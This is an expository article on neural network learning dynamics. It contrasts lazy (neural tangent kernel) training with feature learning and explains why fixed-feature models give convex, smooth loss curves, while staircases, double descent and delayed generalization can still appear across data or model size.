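# Lazy training, feature learning and abrupt learning in neural networks

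## What it means for a network to be lazy, to learn features, and to learn abruptly

A neural network computes its output from its input through one or more hidden layers, using many adjustable weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps that lower the error on the training examples. The numbers that the hidden layers compute for an input are the network's features. In an image classifier, for example, one feature might be high whenever the picture contains a vertical edge. Researchers speak of feature learning, or the rich regime, when training substantially changes these features in response to the data. Training is called lazy when the output comes to fit the data while the features stay almost exactly as the random initial weights made them.

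Some training curves stay flat for a long time and then fall fast, and some skills of large models seem to appear all at once as the models grow. A common explanation is that sudden learning comes from changing features, and that a network with fixed features learns gradually. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a version of this explanation for grokking, in which a network generalizes only long after it has fitted its training set. On that account, the network first fits the data with nearly fixed features that generalize poorly, and its generalization jumps later, once the features have changed.

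"Sudden learning requires changing features" is logically equivalent to "fixed features imply gradual learning". A network that learns features slowly and steadily is consistent with this claim, but a network that learns abruptly with fixed features would contradict it. Whether such a network exists depends a good deal on what "fixed" and "abrupt" mean.

### Linearizing a network

Write f(x; θ) for the network's output on input x with weights θ, and θ₀ for the initial weights. Over a short enough distance a smooth function is nearly a straight line, so while the weights stay close to θ₀,

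f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. The right-hand side is the linearized network. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, point out that every network follows its linearized version at the very start of training. They call training lazy when the two stay close until it stops.

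The linearized network is linear in its weights, but it can still be a very nonlinear function of its input. For example, at the initial weights a₀ and w₀, the neuron a·tanh(wx) has derivative tanh(w₀x) with respect to a and a₀x(1 − tanh²(w₀x)) with respect to w. Both are curves in x, and the linearized neuron adds a weighted sum of them to its initial output. Similarly, c₀ + c₁x + c₂x² is linear in its coefficients, but its graph is a parabola. A linearized network with a million weights has a million such curves to combine, which is enough to fit complicated data, but it cannot change the curves themselves.

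The opposite simplification removes the nonlinear functions from a deep network, leaving a product of matrices that is linear in the input but nonlinear in the weights. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) lists sharp transitions during training among the behaviours of these deep linear networks. So nonlinearity in the weights is the kind to examine when studying abrupt learning.

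How a linearized network learns depends on one object, the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced in *Neural Tangent Kernel*:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀).

Suppose the network takes one training step on an example x′ with label y′, using squared error and learning rate η. The weights move by −η(f(x′) − y′)∇f(x′), and the output at another input x moves by −ηK(x, x′)(f(x′) − y′). The kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a correction at x′ changes the output at x. As long as the gradients keep their initial values, K stays fixed, and training on squared error amounts to kernel regression. The prediction at x is then the network's initial output plus a weighted sum of fixed similarities between x and the training points.

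Jacot and colleagues proved that this happens exactly in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers. For a fully connected network with the paper's scaling, the NTK converges in that limit to a fixed function and stays constant during training. That function depends on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the labels.

Every layer of a lazy network still trains, and changes in the hidden weights contribute to the fit. In a random-feature model, by contrast, the hidden layer is frozen and only the output weights train. Jacot and colleagues remark that as the layers of a lazy network widen, the change in each activation shrinks, but the collective effect of these changes remains significant.

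### One hidden layer, two output scales

Consider a network with N hidden neurons,

f(x) = s · Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢx),

where φ is a smooth nonlinear function and s is a fixed output scale. The initial aᵢ and wᵢ are random, of size about 1, with either sign. The input x and the label y are ordinary numbers of size about 1, and so is the initial error r = f(x) − y. One step of gradient descent on squared error changes the weight into neuron i by

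Δwᵢ = −η r s · aᵢφ′(wᵢx)x.

To first order this moves the output by

s · aᵢφ′(wᵢx)x · Δwᵢ = −η r s² · (aᵢφ′(wᵢx)x)².

Because of the square, every neuron moves the output in the direction that reduces the error, so the N contributions add up instead of cancelling. Their sum is about ηs²N. The output weights aᵢ follow the same pattern. For the output to change at a useful rate without blowing up, ηs²N has to be about 1.

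If s is 1/√N, the suitable learning rate is about 1 and each weight moves by about 1/√N, which is 0.01 for 10,000 neurons. Together the neurons make the full correction, each supplying roughly a ten-thousandth of it, while the hidden activations shift by about one percent. The network is lazy because the gradients, and therefore K, stay practically the same as at initialization.

Now let s be 1/N. The suitable learning rate is about N, so each weight moves by about N · 1/N = 1, which is about its initial size. The step therefore clearly changes both the features and the kernel.

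These two networks have the same architecture, width and random weights, and they start at the same speed because ηs² equals 1/N in both. They differ in how far each weight must move to produce the same correction. Yang and Hu (2020) work through this example in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* and obtain the same exponents. They also classify what happens when the learning rate does not suit the scale.

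| Output scale | Learning rate | Each weight moves by about | The output moves by about | As N grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√N | 1 | 1/√N | 1 | lazy |
| 1/N | N | 1 | 1 | learns features |
| 1/N | 1 | 1/N | 1/N | learns nothing |
| 1/√N | N | √N | more and more | blows up |

The 1/N scaling makes the output an average over neurons, so in the limit of a very wide network, called the mean-field limit, the output depends only on the distribution of the neurons, and training moves that distribution. Simon and colleagues trace this limit to several groups working at about the same time, among them Mei, Montanari and Nguyen, whose *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks* appeared in 2018. Dynamical mean-field theory takes a similar approach to deeper networks by following their kernels. Yang and Hu found a scaling rule, the maximal update parameterization or μP, that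 keeps every layer of a deep network learning features as the width grows. *On Feature Learning in Neural Networks with Global Convergence Guarantees* (2022) confirms the pairing in the table for a deeper network in which only some layers are trained. With output scale 1/N, the learning rate should grow in proportion to the width, and this scaling is equivalent to μP.

The choice of scale affects both test error and the usefulness of pretraining. Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer networks of growing width to imitate a network with three hidden neurons on 100-dimensional inputs. Test error rose as the networks widened with the 1/√N scale, but stayed close to zero with 1/N. Yang and Hu conclude that if pretraining leaves the features unchanged, a new output layer trained on top of them gains nothing from it. In their test on word embeddings, the kernel limit left the names of American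 cities and states scattered essentially at random, while the feature-learning limit separated cities from states.

Yang and Hu also prove a dichotomy. Within a broad family of scaling rules, any rule under which training neither blows up nor stalls gives, at infinite width, either feature learning or training with a fixed kernel, never both. The theorem covers a number of training steps that does not grow with width, and it requires conditions on the nonlinearity. When those conditions fail, they give as a counterexample a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearity, in which only the first layer trains. Its hidden activations can change arbitrarily, but its kernel stays fixed because its output is linear in the trained weights. This network learns features in the sense that its activations change, yet it is still a kernel method. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the definition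 of feature learning is much debated, and that the only agreed minimum is that the hidden activations on a given input must change. For studying the shape of a learning curve, it is safer to measure the kernel than the activations, because a fixed kernel makes the training equations linear.

### Other routes to laziness

The calculation might suggest that width causes laziness. Chizat and colleagues argue that scale causes it, and that width matters only because the usual conventions let the scale grow with it. For squared error they give a criterion. Training is lazy when

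κ = ‖f₀ − y‖ · ‖∇²f‖ / ‖∇f‖²

is much smaller than 1, with everything taken at the initial weights. The factor ‖f₀ − y‖ is the distance the output has to travel, ∇f is its slope in the weights, and ∇²f is its curvature, meaning how quickly that slope changes. A small κ means that the output can reach the labels before the slope has changed noticeably. The condition is sufficient and not necessary, so a network with a large κ may turn out to be lazy anyway.

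Multiplying the network's output by a factor α, the laziness scale, multiplies both slope and curvature by α, so κ shrinks as 1/α, provided the initial output stays near zero. Subtracting the initial output, or pairing each neuron with a copy of opposite sign, ensures this. Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, the weights then move by an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/α. Many papers instead use a richness parameter γ that runs in the opposite direction, so large α and small γ both mean lazy. Because 1/√N is 1/N multiplied by √N, using the 1/√N width scaling instead of 1/N is equivalent to setting α = √N, which grows with width.

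Large initial weights have the same effect. In a network of q layers with ReLU activations (which pass positive values and set negative ones to zero) and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by λ multiplies the output by λ to the power q. Doubling the initial weights of a two-layer network therefore quadruples its output scale.

The labels are a less obvious route. For squared error,

(αf − y)² = α²(f − y/α)²,

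so scaling the output up by α is equivalent to scaling the labels down by α, apart from a constant that the learning rate can absorb. A network that starts near zero and has to reach only small labels barely needs to move. Someone who predicts house prices in millions of dollars rather than in dollars has pushed the network towards the lazy regime, perhaps without intending to.

Simon and colleagues repeat an experiment by Chizat and colleagues to show the effect of the output scale α alone. They train a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. When α = 0.1, the neurons' weights grow and cluster around the three directions that the small network uses. When α = 30, the weights hardly move, but the loss still drops.

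Lazy training lowers accuracy on real images, but the lack of learned features explains only part of the drop. Chizat and colleagues trained a widened VGG-11, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It reached 89.7 percent test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7 percent with α set to ten million. The lazy network reached only 61.0 percent on its own training images, which they attribute to a numerically ill-conditioned problem. They also cite a different method with fixed random features that scored 84.2 percent. Learned features therefore had an advantage of 5.5 points over the best fixed features in this comparison, much less than the 28-point gap between ordinary and lazy training.

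### What counts as abrupt

Learning is abrupt when performance improves rapidly after a long period of little improvement, but this definition is incomplete. Zhao insists that any claim of sudden ability must specify what is varying, which distribution of questions the model faces, and how the answers are scored. Omitting any of these causes much confusion.

A learning curve can plot performance against training time, the amount of data or the size of the model. A curve over training time follows one network, whereas a curve over data or model size compares separately trained networks and usually shows only their final performance. A jump along one axis need not appear along another. For example, a network's error may stay on a plateau for most of training and then drop suddenly, while the final error still falls smoothly as the training set grows.

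An abrupt change along one axis can also produce a jump along another. Suppose that larger models leave a plateau sooner, and that an experimenter trains every model for the same number of steps. Models just too small to have left the plateau will score badly, and slightly larger ones will score well. The plot against model size will then show a jump, but only because the smaller models needed more steps, and a longer run would have removed it. The scale of the axis also affects whether a change looks abrupt. An ordinary exponential decay has no plateau on a linear time axis, but it looks flat and then falls on a logarithmic one.

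The way a model is scored can also create a jump. If its chance of getting each digit right climbs steadily from 80 to 98 percent and errors are independent, its share of fully correct 20-digit answers rises from about 1 percent to about 67 percent.

Then there is the difference between a steep rise and a true discontinuity. A finite network under small training steps changes its loss by a small amount each time, so what looks like a cliff on a plot becomes a slope when one zooms in. A discontinuity in the strict sense exists only in a limit, in which the width, the input dimension or some other size goes to infinity. Take the curve

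A(λ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−S(λ − λ_c))),

where λ is whatever varies, λ_c is the critical value and S is the size of the system. For every finite S the curve is perfectly smooth. It climbs from 10 to 90 percent over an interval of about 4.4/S, which is 0.44 for a system of size 10 and 0.0044 for a system of size 1,000. Only at infinite S does it become a step.

Zhao treats this as the template for a genuine transition, in which the curves for finite systems are smooth but approach a sharp limit, and the width of the rise shrinks at a definite rate as the system grows. One steep curve is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition. Convincing evidence is a series of increasingly large systems in which the rise keeps getting steeper around the same critical point.

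*The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes* (Karkada, 2024) describes the divide between lazy training and feature learning with one exponent, r. When a hidden layer of width n updates, its activation vector changes by a length that grows as n to the power r. The vector itself has length about √n, so at r = ½ the features change by as much as their own size. At r = 0, the NTK case, each activation moves by about 1/√n. At infinite width, training is lazy for every r below ½ and switches discontinuously to feature learning at r = ½. At finite width, the behaviour changes smoothly as r goes from 0 to ½.

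The difference is large at realistic sizes. With r = 0.4, the relative change in the features is n to the power −0.1, which goes to zero as n grows but is still around 40 percent at a width of 10,000 and 10 percent at ten billion. This network is therefore lazy in the theoretical sense, even though its features change measurably at these widths. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) similarly cautions that whether the passage from lazy to feature-learning behaviour involves a sharp transition depends on the model.

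## Why a network with fixed features has smooth learning curves

When the kernel stays fixed, training on squared error follows a linear equation that one can solve exactly. Take n training examples, let r be the list of errors (prediction minus label), and let the loss be L = ½Σrᵢ². With very small steps, the corrections from all the examples add up to

dr/dt = −K r,

where K is the n × n table of kernel values between the training examples. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, use this equation to carry results about kernel regression over to wide networks.

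### One exponential for each mode

Suppose two training examples have similar inputs, so that K has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 off it. The sum of the two errors then shrinks at rate 1.9 and their difference at rate 0.1. The network therefore fits the average of the two labels 19 times as fast as it fits the difference between them.

For n examples there are n such combinations of errors, known as eigenmodes or simply modes, and K multiplies each by a number, its eigenvalue λₖ. If cₖ is the error in mode k, then dcₖ/dt = −λₖcₖ, so

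cₖ(t) = cₖ(0) exp(−λₖt) and L(t) = ½ Σₖ cₖ(0)² exp(−2λₖt).

No eigenvalue can be negative, because K is a table of inner products. For any list of numbers v, vᵀKv equals the squared length of Σvᵢ∇f(xᵢ). So the error in a mode either shrinks or, if its eigenvalue is zero, stays the same.

Every term in L(t) falls fastest at the start and then more and more slowly, so L(t) does too. The percentage rate of improvement also declines. At any moment, that rate is twice the average eigenvalue, with each mode weighted by its share of the remaining error. The average falls over time because the modes with large eigenvalues shrink fastest.

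In this example, three modes have eigenvalues 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, and each starts with a squared error of 1, so the total starts at 3.

| Time | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Total | Fall since the row above | Fall per unit of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.82 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 2.12 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 0.30 | 0.033 |
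| 100 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.98 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 0.0078 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.30 | 0.00033 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.000076 |

The fall per unit of time gets smaller in every row, but the total fall from one row to the next goes up and down. A plot with a logarithmic time axis spaces the rows equally, so it shows a staircase.

The squared error of a single mode drops from 90 to 10 percent of its starting value between λt = 0.053 and λt = 1.15, a factor of about 22 in time for any eigenvalue λ. On a logarithmic time axis covering six powers of ten, the drop takes up less than a quarter of the width, and the curve is flat on both sides. So a staircase on such an axis is not evidence that the features changed.

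Steps stay visible only if neighbouring eigenvalues differ by well over a factor of 22. Suppose instead that the eigenvalues follow a power law, λₖ = 1/k^b, and that mode k starts with squared error 1/k^a, where a is greater than 1. With b = 2, the second eigenvalue is a quarter of the first, and the eleventh is only about 17 percent below the tenth, so the steps overlap heavily. By time t, training has mostly removed the modes up to about k = t^(1/b). Adding up the modes beyond that point gives

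L(t) ∝ t^(−(a−1)/b).

The loss curve is a straight line on a log-log plot. With a = 1.5 and b = 2, the loss falls as t^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much training.

### Convex losses give convex curves

Language models usually train on cross-entropy, which penalizes a low probability for the correct answer. With this loss, the errors no longer follow a linear equation, so the learning curve is no longer a sum of exponentials. The loss still cannot start to fall faster as training continues.

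As Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) note in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, a linearized network is linear in its weights under any loss. Cross-entropy, like squared error, is a convex function of the network's outputs. A convex function of a linear function is convex, so the loss is convex in the weights, and its matrix of second derivatives H has no negative eigenvalues. Now let the weights follow gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, dθ/dt = −∇L. Then

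dL/dt = −‖∇L‖²

d²L/dt² = 2 ∇Lᵀ H ∇L ≥ 0.

*Are Convex Optimization Curves Convex?* (Barzilai, Shamir and Zamani, 2025) gives this proof and extends the result to smooth convex losses that lack second derivatives. The loss falls at a rate equal to the squared length of the gradient, and that rate never increases. If an hour of training lowers the loss by 0.01, no later hour can lower it by more, so the loss cannot plateau and then fall faster.

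The theorem limits how fast the error can fall later in training, but not how much it can fall in total. At time 10 in the table, the error was falling by less than 0.02 per unit of time, and 1.82 of the original 3 remained. Nearly all of the remaining error eventually disappeared, but this took a thousand times as long as the training up to that point. So the error may still have a long way to fall even when the curve is nearly flat.

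Real networks are only approximately linear in their weights, so it helps to know how much the kernel must change before the curve can steepen. For squared error and gradient flow, dr/dt = −Kr holds for every network at every moment, provided K is the kernel at the current weights. Differentiating the loss twice gives

d²L/dt² = 2‖Kr‖² − rᵀ(dK/dt)r.

The term 2‖Kr‖² always flattens the curve. The fall can speed up only if the kernel grows along the current errors fast enough for the other term to outweigh this one.

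With a single mode, the loss L falls at speed 2λL, so the speed rises only while the eigenvalue λ grows by a larger percentage than L shrinks. Because L only shrinks, a tenfold increase in speed requires at least a tenfold increase in λ. If λ changes by only one percent during training, the speed can never exceed its starting value by more than one percent. A small departure from lazy training therefore does not produce a dramatic late drop in the loss, at least in this simple case.

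Kumar and colleagues point out that training with cross-entropy can eventually make a nonlinear network deviate from its linearization. The theorem then covers only the part of training before that happens.

### Where the guarantee stops

Because gradient descent takes finite steps, the shape of the loss curve depends on the step size. Barzilai and colleagues prove that the curve stays convex for step sizes up to 1.75 divided by the largest curvature of the loss. With a numerator between 1.75 and 2, the loss still falls at every step, but a later step may reduce it more than an earlier one. Their counterexample is the function that equals x²/2 up to x = 1 and continues as the straight line x − ½, so its largest curvature is 1. Starting at x = −1.8 with a step size of 1.9, the loss goes from 1.62 to 1.12 and then to 0.04, so the second step reduces the loss about twice as much as the first.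 *Convexity of Optimization Curves* (Le, 2025) restates the 1.75 threshold as tight.

Squared error with a fixed kernel has a stronger guarantee than this general bound. Each step of size η multiplies the squared error in mode k by the same factor, (1 − ηλₖ)², so the improvements keep shrinking at every step size for which training converges.

Momentum breaks the guarantee even for one mode. With momentum, the weights move roughly like a heavy ball rolling downhill from rest, slowly at first and then faster, so the loss curve starts flat.

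Changes to the learning rate can also make the loss fall suddenly. During warm-up, when the learning rate climbs from a very small value, the loss may fall slowly at first and then quickly. If the steps are small, plotting the loss against the cumulative sum of the learning rates instead of the number of steps removes this effect. When training uses random batches, lowering the learning rate can also cause a sudden improvement, because smaller steps reduce the noise that was keeping the loss high.

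Finally, the theorem covers only the loss that training descends, not accuracy or the error on a test set or on another kind of question. If training uses fresh examples throughout, it descends the expected loss on new data, so with small steps the guarantee extends to that loss.

### Learning curves over data

Each point on a data curve comes from a separately trained model, so we can infer little about the curve's shape from a theorem about one training run. Explaining the shape requires calculating what kernel regression learns from n examples once training has finished.

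The modes are now functions of the input. Averaging K(x, x′)φₖ(x′) over the inputs x′ gives λₖφₖ(x), and the target function is a weighted sum of the φₖ with coefficients vₖ. For a large training set, the eigenvalues of the n × n table are about n times these λₖ. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, find that kernel regression recovers, on average, the share

sₖ = λₖ / (λₖ + κ)

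of each coefficient. The same κ applies to every mode, and it solves

n = Σₖ λₖ/(λₖ + κ) + δ/κ.

Here δ is the ridge, a penalty on large weights. It is zero for a network that fits its training set perfectly. The right-hand side falls smoothly as κ rises, so κ falls smoothly as n grows. The model has learned little of a mode when κ is far above the mode's eigenvalue, half of it when the two are equal, and nearly all of it when κ is far below.

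Without a ridge, the shares add up to n, the number of training examples. Raising one eigenvalue can only lower the shares of the other modes, and an extra example never lowers the share of any mode. Simon and colleagues prove that these statements hold exactly. They also tested the sum on ten points spaced around a circle, using each of the ten eigenfunctions in turn as the target. The shares added up to n exactly for kernel regression and approximately for wide networks of several depths and activation functions.

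The formula for the individual shares has a weaker basis because its derivation treats the kernel's features as independent Gaussian variables. Experiments support this assumption, and Bordelon and colleagues had already derived an equivalent formula using two other approximate methods. According to *The Eigenlearning Framework*, Canatar and colleagues' 2021 results are also consistent with the formula.

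To see the budget at work, take 300 modes in three groups of 100, with eigenvalues 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, and no ridge.

| Training examples | κ | Share learned, λ = 1 | Share learned, λ = 0.01 | Share learned, λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.04 | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| 150 | 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 1% |
| 200 | 0.001 | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| 250 | 0.0001 | 100% | 99% | 51% |

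Each group starts to improve well before the previous one is fully learned, so the learning curve is smooth, but it need not be convex. If each group contributes a squared size of 1 to the target, the squared error of the average prediction falls by 0.41 between 50 and 100 examples and by 0.60 between 100 and 150. In high-dimensional problems, this unevenness can sharpen into steps at successive polynomial degrees.

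The full test error is

n / (n − Σₖ sₖ²) × (Σₖ (1 − sₖ)²vₖ² + noise).

The sum in the brackets shrinks steadily with more data. The factor in front measures how strongly the model overfits, and it is large when the eigenvalues drop sharply around the nth one. In the example it is about 6 at n = 100, and a factor this large can make the test error rise with more data, as in double descent. So in the theory, the shares grow smoothly for every kernel, but the error falls smoothly only when the eigenvalues have no large gaps or a suitable ridge keeps this factor small.

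### Spectral bias and power laws in data

Fixed kernels learn the modes with large eigenvalues first as training time or the amount of data increases, which is called spectral bias. Bordelon and colleagues show that an additional training example reduces the error by a larger percentage in modes with larger eigenvalues. For a fully connected network with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the modes are waves on the sphere. If the kernel's eigenvalues fall with frequency, it learns slowly varying functions before rapidly varying ones.

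How fast a lazy network learns a task therefore depends on kernel-task alignment, the extent to which the target lies in the modes with large eigenvalues. Kumar and colleagues analyze a small network whose neurons compute h + (ε/2)h². On D-dimensional Gaussian inputs, its initial kernel has eigenvalue 1/D for linear functions and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones. With D = 100 and ε = 1, the eigenvalues are 0.01 and 0.0002, so a quadratic target needs about 50 times as much training as a linear one. Learning the quadratic target also takes on the order of 5,000 examples, while a network that changes its features can learn it from far fewer.

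If the eigenvalues fall as k^(−b) and the target's squared coefficients as k^(−a), then n examples are enough to learn roughly the first n modes, and the rest contribute an error proportional to n^(−(a−1)). Bordelon and colleagues derive this law for kernel regression without a ridge, with the exponent capped at 2b because the learned modes still contribute a small error. For a = 1.5 and b = 2, the exponent is 0.5, so halving the error takes four times as much data, compared with the 16 times as much training found above. The exponents for data and time can therefore differ even in one model, and feature learning can change both.

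These formulas describe some real networks well. Bordelon and colleagues compared them with a two-layer network of 10,000 hidden neurons on synthetic data and with a network trained on subsets of 8,000 handwritten digits. In both cases the measured test errors were close to the theoretical curves. The networks were wide and used the scaling that makes wide networks lazy, so the comparison tests the theory under conditions where it is expected to hold.

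Spectral bias can also cause a model to gain a skill and then lose it as the amount of training data grows. In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) train fixed-feature kernels to take several input-output examples of a linear rule and apply the rule to a new input. The training rules come from a limited pool. With little data, the kernel learns the average rule in the pool. With more, it approximates a general method that works for new rules, and with still more it memorizes the pool. In their example with 16 rules, the error on the training rules falls throughout, while the error on new rules reaches a minimum and then rises. The predicted curves closely matched experiments with up to 50,000 training contexts.

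### What a finite width adds

The output of a random-feature model is exactly linear in the trained weights at any width, so the convexity theorem applies to it without the approximation required for a lazy network.

A model of width N, meaning one with N random features, has a kernel with at most N non-zero eigenvalues, and each mode can take up at most one unit of the learning budget. Together the modes can therefore take up at most N units, however many examples are available. Width sets the limit only when there are plenty of examples, because with few the amount of data sets a lower one.

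To estimate roughly how the error depends on model size, suppose that N random features span about the same functions as the first N modes of an infinitely wide model. With unlimited data and the power-law spectrum from before, the remaining error is proportional to N^(−(a−1)), so widening the model lowers the error gradually, just as adding data does. The assumption may fail for a particular choice of features that doesn't capture the leading modes efficiently.

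### A scaling law for lazy transformers

Most theories of scaling laws treat linear models, kernels or random features. *Unifying Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Transformers Scaling Law* (Yang, 2025) derives a scaling law for transformers by keeping them in the lazy regime. With n training sequences and total compute C, the error above the unavoidable minimum at first falls exponentially in C/n⁷. Once C exceeds roughly n⁷, up to logarithmic and noise factors, more compute helps only if the dataset grows too. The error then falls as C^(−1/7), so halving it takes 128 times as much compute.

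Yang calls the change between the two stages a phase transition. Improvement goes from fast to slow, the opposite of a plateau that ends in a sudden drop.

The derivation assumes squared error, gradient flow and a kernel with strictly positive eigenvalues. It also requires the network's width to grow at least as fast as n³, where n is the number of training sequences. For a thousand sequences, that means a width of around a billion, before including factors for sequence length and embedding size, and real language models are far narrower than that.

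The exponent depends on these choices. Three of the seven powers of n come from the number of weights that the proof requires, and one comes from processing n sequences in each pass. Two more come from shrinking the network's output in proportion to 1/n, which slows training in proportion to n². The last comes from averaging the loss over the examples. A proof that worked with narrower networks would give a different exponent, so we can infer little about language from the value 1/7.

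As a qualitative check, Yang compares the theory with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models. For a Pythia model with 70 million weights, an exponential fits the loss early in training and a power law fits it later, with an exponent of 0.087 compared with the theoretical 0.143. Training used cross-entropy loss and AdamW, an optimizer with momentum, which violates several of the theory's assumptions. Yang also notes that any sufficiently large lazy network would show the two-stage shape, and that the analysis excludes μP and other training in which features change substantially. A loss curve of this shape is therefore weak evidence that the models were lazy.

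## Abrupt behaviour that fixed-feature models can still show

The convexity argument covers only how the loss that gradient descent minimizes changes as a single model trains. In a model with fixed features, other quantities can still change quite suddenly during training, and performance can also change suddenly as something other than training time varies.

### Steps in data and in model size

A rotation-invariant kernel depends only on the lengths of its two inputs and the angle between them. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, no direction is special, so all the new functions that appear at a given polynomial degree share one eigenvalue. In d dimensions, there are about d^k/k! of these functions at degree k. For d = 100, there are 100 linear functions, 5,049 quadratic ones and 171,600 cubic ones. Since each function can take up one unit of the learning budget, a general quadratic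 target takes thousands of examples and a cubic one takes hundreds of thousands.

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) proved in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that when the number of examples n lies well between d^k and d^(k+1), where d is the input dimension, kernel methods can fit at most a polynomial of degree k, and that kernel regression reaches this limit. With d = 100, 1,000 examples are enough to fit the linear part of a target, and 100,000 are enough to fit the quadratic part as well. Plotted against log n / log d, the theoretical error curve is a staircase with a drop at every whole number, and these two dataset sizes fall at 1.5 and 2.5.

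Misiakiewicz (2022), in *Spectrum of inner-product kernel matrices in the polynomial regime*, describes what the kernel has learned partway through a drop in test error, when n is a fixed multiple of d^k. It fits all of the target's components of degree below k, part of the degree-k component and nothing of higher degree. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Learning Curves and Higher-Order Scaling Limits for Dot Product Kernel Regression*, give exact formulas for the test error in the same regime.

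The budget equation for κ shows why the drop is smooth when one looks at it closely. Let B be the number of functions at degree k and s the share of them that the kernel has learned. The higher degrees have eigenvalues far below κ, so together they act like an extra ridge. Leaving out the lower degrees, which use comparatively few examples, the equation becomes

n/B = s + ζ s/(1 − s),

where ζ is the kernel's total weight above degree k, plus the ridge, divided by its weight at degree k. The dimension enters only through B. Plotted against n/B, or against n/d^k, the curve therefore has the same smooth shape in every dimension. With ζ = 1, going from 10 to 90 percent learned always takes about 47 times as much data. A log n / log d axis divides the logarithm of that factor by log d, which squeezes the same curve into a narrower and narrower strip.

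| Input dimension d | Quadratic functions | Examples for 10% of the quadratic part | Examples for 90% | Width of the step in log n / log d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5,049 | 1,100 | 50,000 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 50 million | 11 million | 500 million | 0.42 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 110 billion | 5 trillion | 0.28 |

At d = 100 there are only 34 times as many cubic functions as quadratic ones, so the cubic step begins before the quadratic one has finished, and the staircase is barely visible. A smaller ζ sharpens the steps (with ζ = 0.1 the factor is 16 instead of 47), but they become true jumps only in the limit of infinite dimension. The steps also depend on large groups of equal eigenvalues, which a power-law spectrum lacks.

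The convexity argument does not rule out such steps, because it applies only within a single training run. Each run used to plot a staircase can have a convex loss curve.

Performance can also jump as model size grows. Ghorbani and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, a random-feature model with well between d^k and d^(k+1) features fits only the part of the target up to degree k. A linearized two-layer network with the same number of neurons fits one degree higher, which makes sense because each neuron has d trainable input weights. So at d = 100, a random-feature model with 1,000 neurons fails on a purely quadratic target however long it trains, while one with 100,000 neurons succeeds. Someone who tested only those two sizes might well report that a new ability emerged with scale, although neither model learned any features.

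### Test error that peaks and then collapses

More data can also make a fixed-feature model worse for a while and then suddenly much better. One example is a random-feature model with 100 features of equal eigenvalue and no ridge, trained on a target of squared size 1 with label noise of variance 0.1. For n training examples, the test-error formula for kernel regression gives (1 − n/100) + 0.1/(1 − n/100) when n < 100, and 0.1·n/(n − 100) when n > 100.

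| Training examples | Target not yet learned | Amplified noise | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 68 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| 90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| 105 | 0 | 2.10 | 2.10 |
| 110 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The error falls until about 68 examples, rises steeply as the number of examples approaches the number of features, and then falls sharply. Researchers call this pattern double descent. At 100 examples, exactly one setting of the 100 weights fits every label, including the noise. The examples barely constrain some combinations of weights, so fitting the noise along those combinations requires very large weights, which make predictions on new inputs very inaccurate. When there are far fewer examples, many settings fit, and gradient descent from zero finds the smallest of them. The noise averages out once there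 are far more examples than features. If the number of examples is fixed at 100 and the number of features varies, the error peaks near 100 features for the same reason.

In this example the peak disappears when the labels are exact. Real random-feature models usually still have a peak, because they cannot represent the whole target and the missing part acts like noise. Misiakiewicz proves a version of this for kernel regression on the sphere. While the kernel is learning degree k, the part of the target above that degree acts as noise, so the test error can peak each time the number of examples passes the number of functions at a new degree. Whether it peaks depends on ζ and on how much of the target lies above degree k. The higher degrees also act as extra ridge regularization, which keeps the peaks finite even when the explicit ridge is zero.

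Only the sensitivity to noise changes abruptly in this example, and gradient descent does not minimize that.

### Generalization that arrives late

Within a single training run, gradient descent follows the slope of the training loss, and the test loss moves only as a side effect:

dL_test/dt = −∇L_test · ∇L_train.

The right-hand side can be positive and need not shrink over time. For instance, suppose the error at a test input is 2e^(−t) − e^(−2t), the sum of two modes with opposite signs. It starts at 1 with a slope of zero. The squared error drops by 0.02 between t = 0 and t = 0.1 and by 0.08 between t = 0.5 and t = 0.6, even though both modes only decay. A long flat stretch would need many modes whose large contributions nearly cancel, so it is possible with a fixed kernel but not typical.

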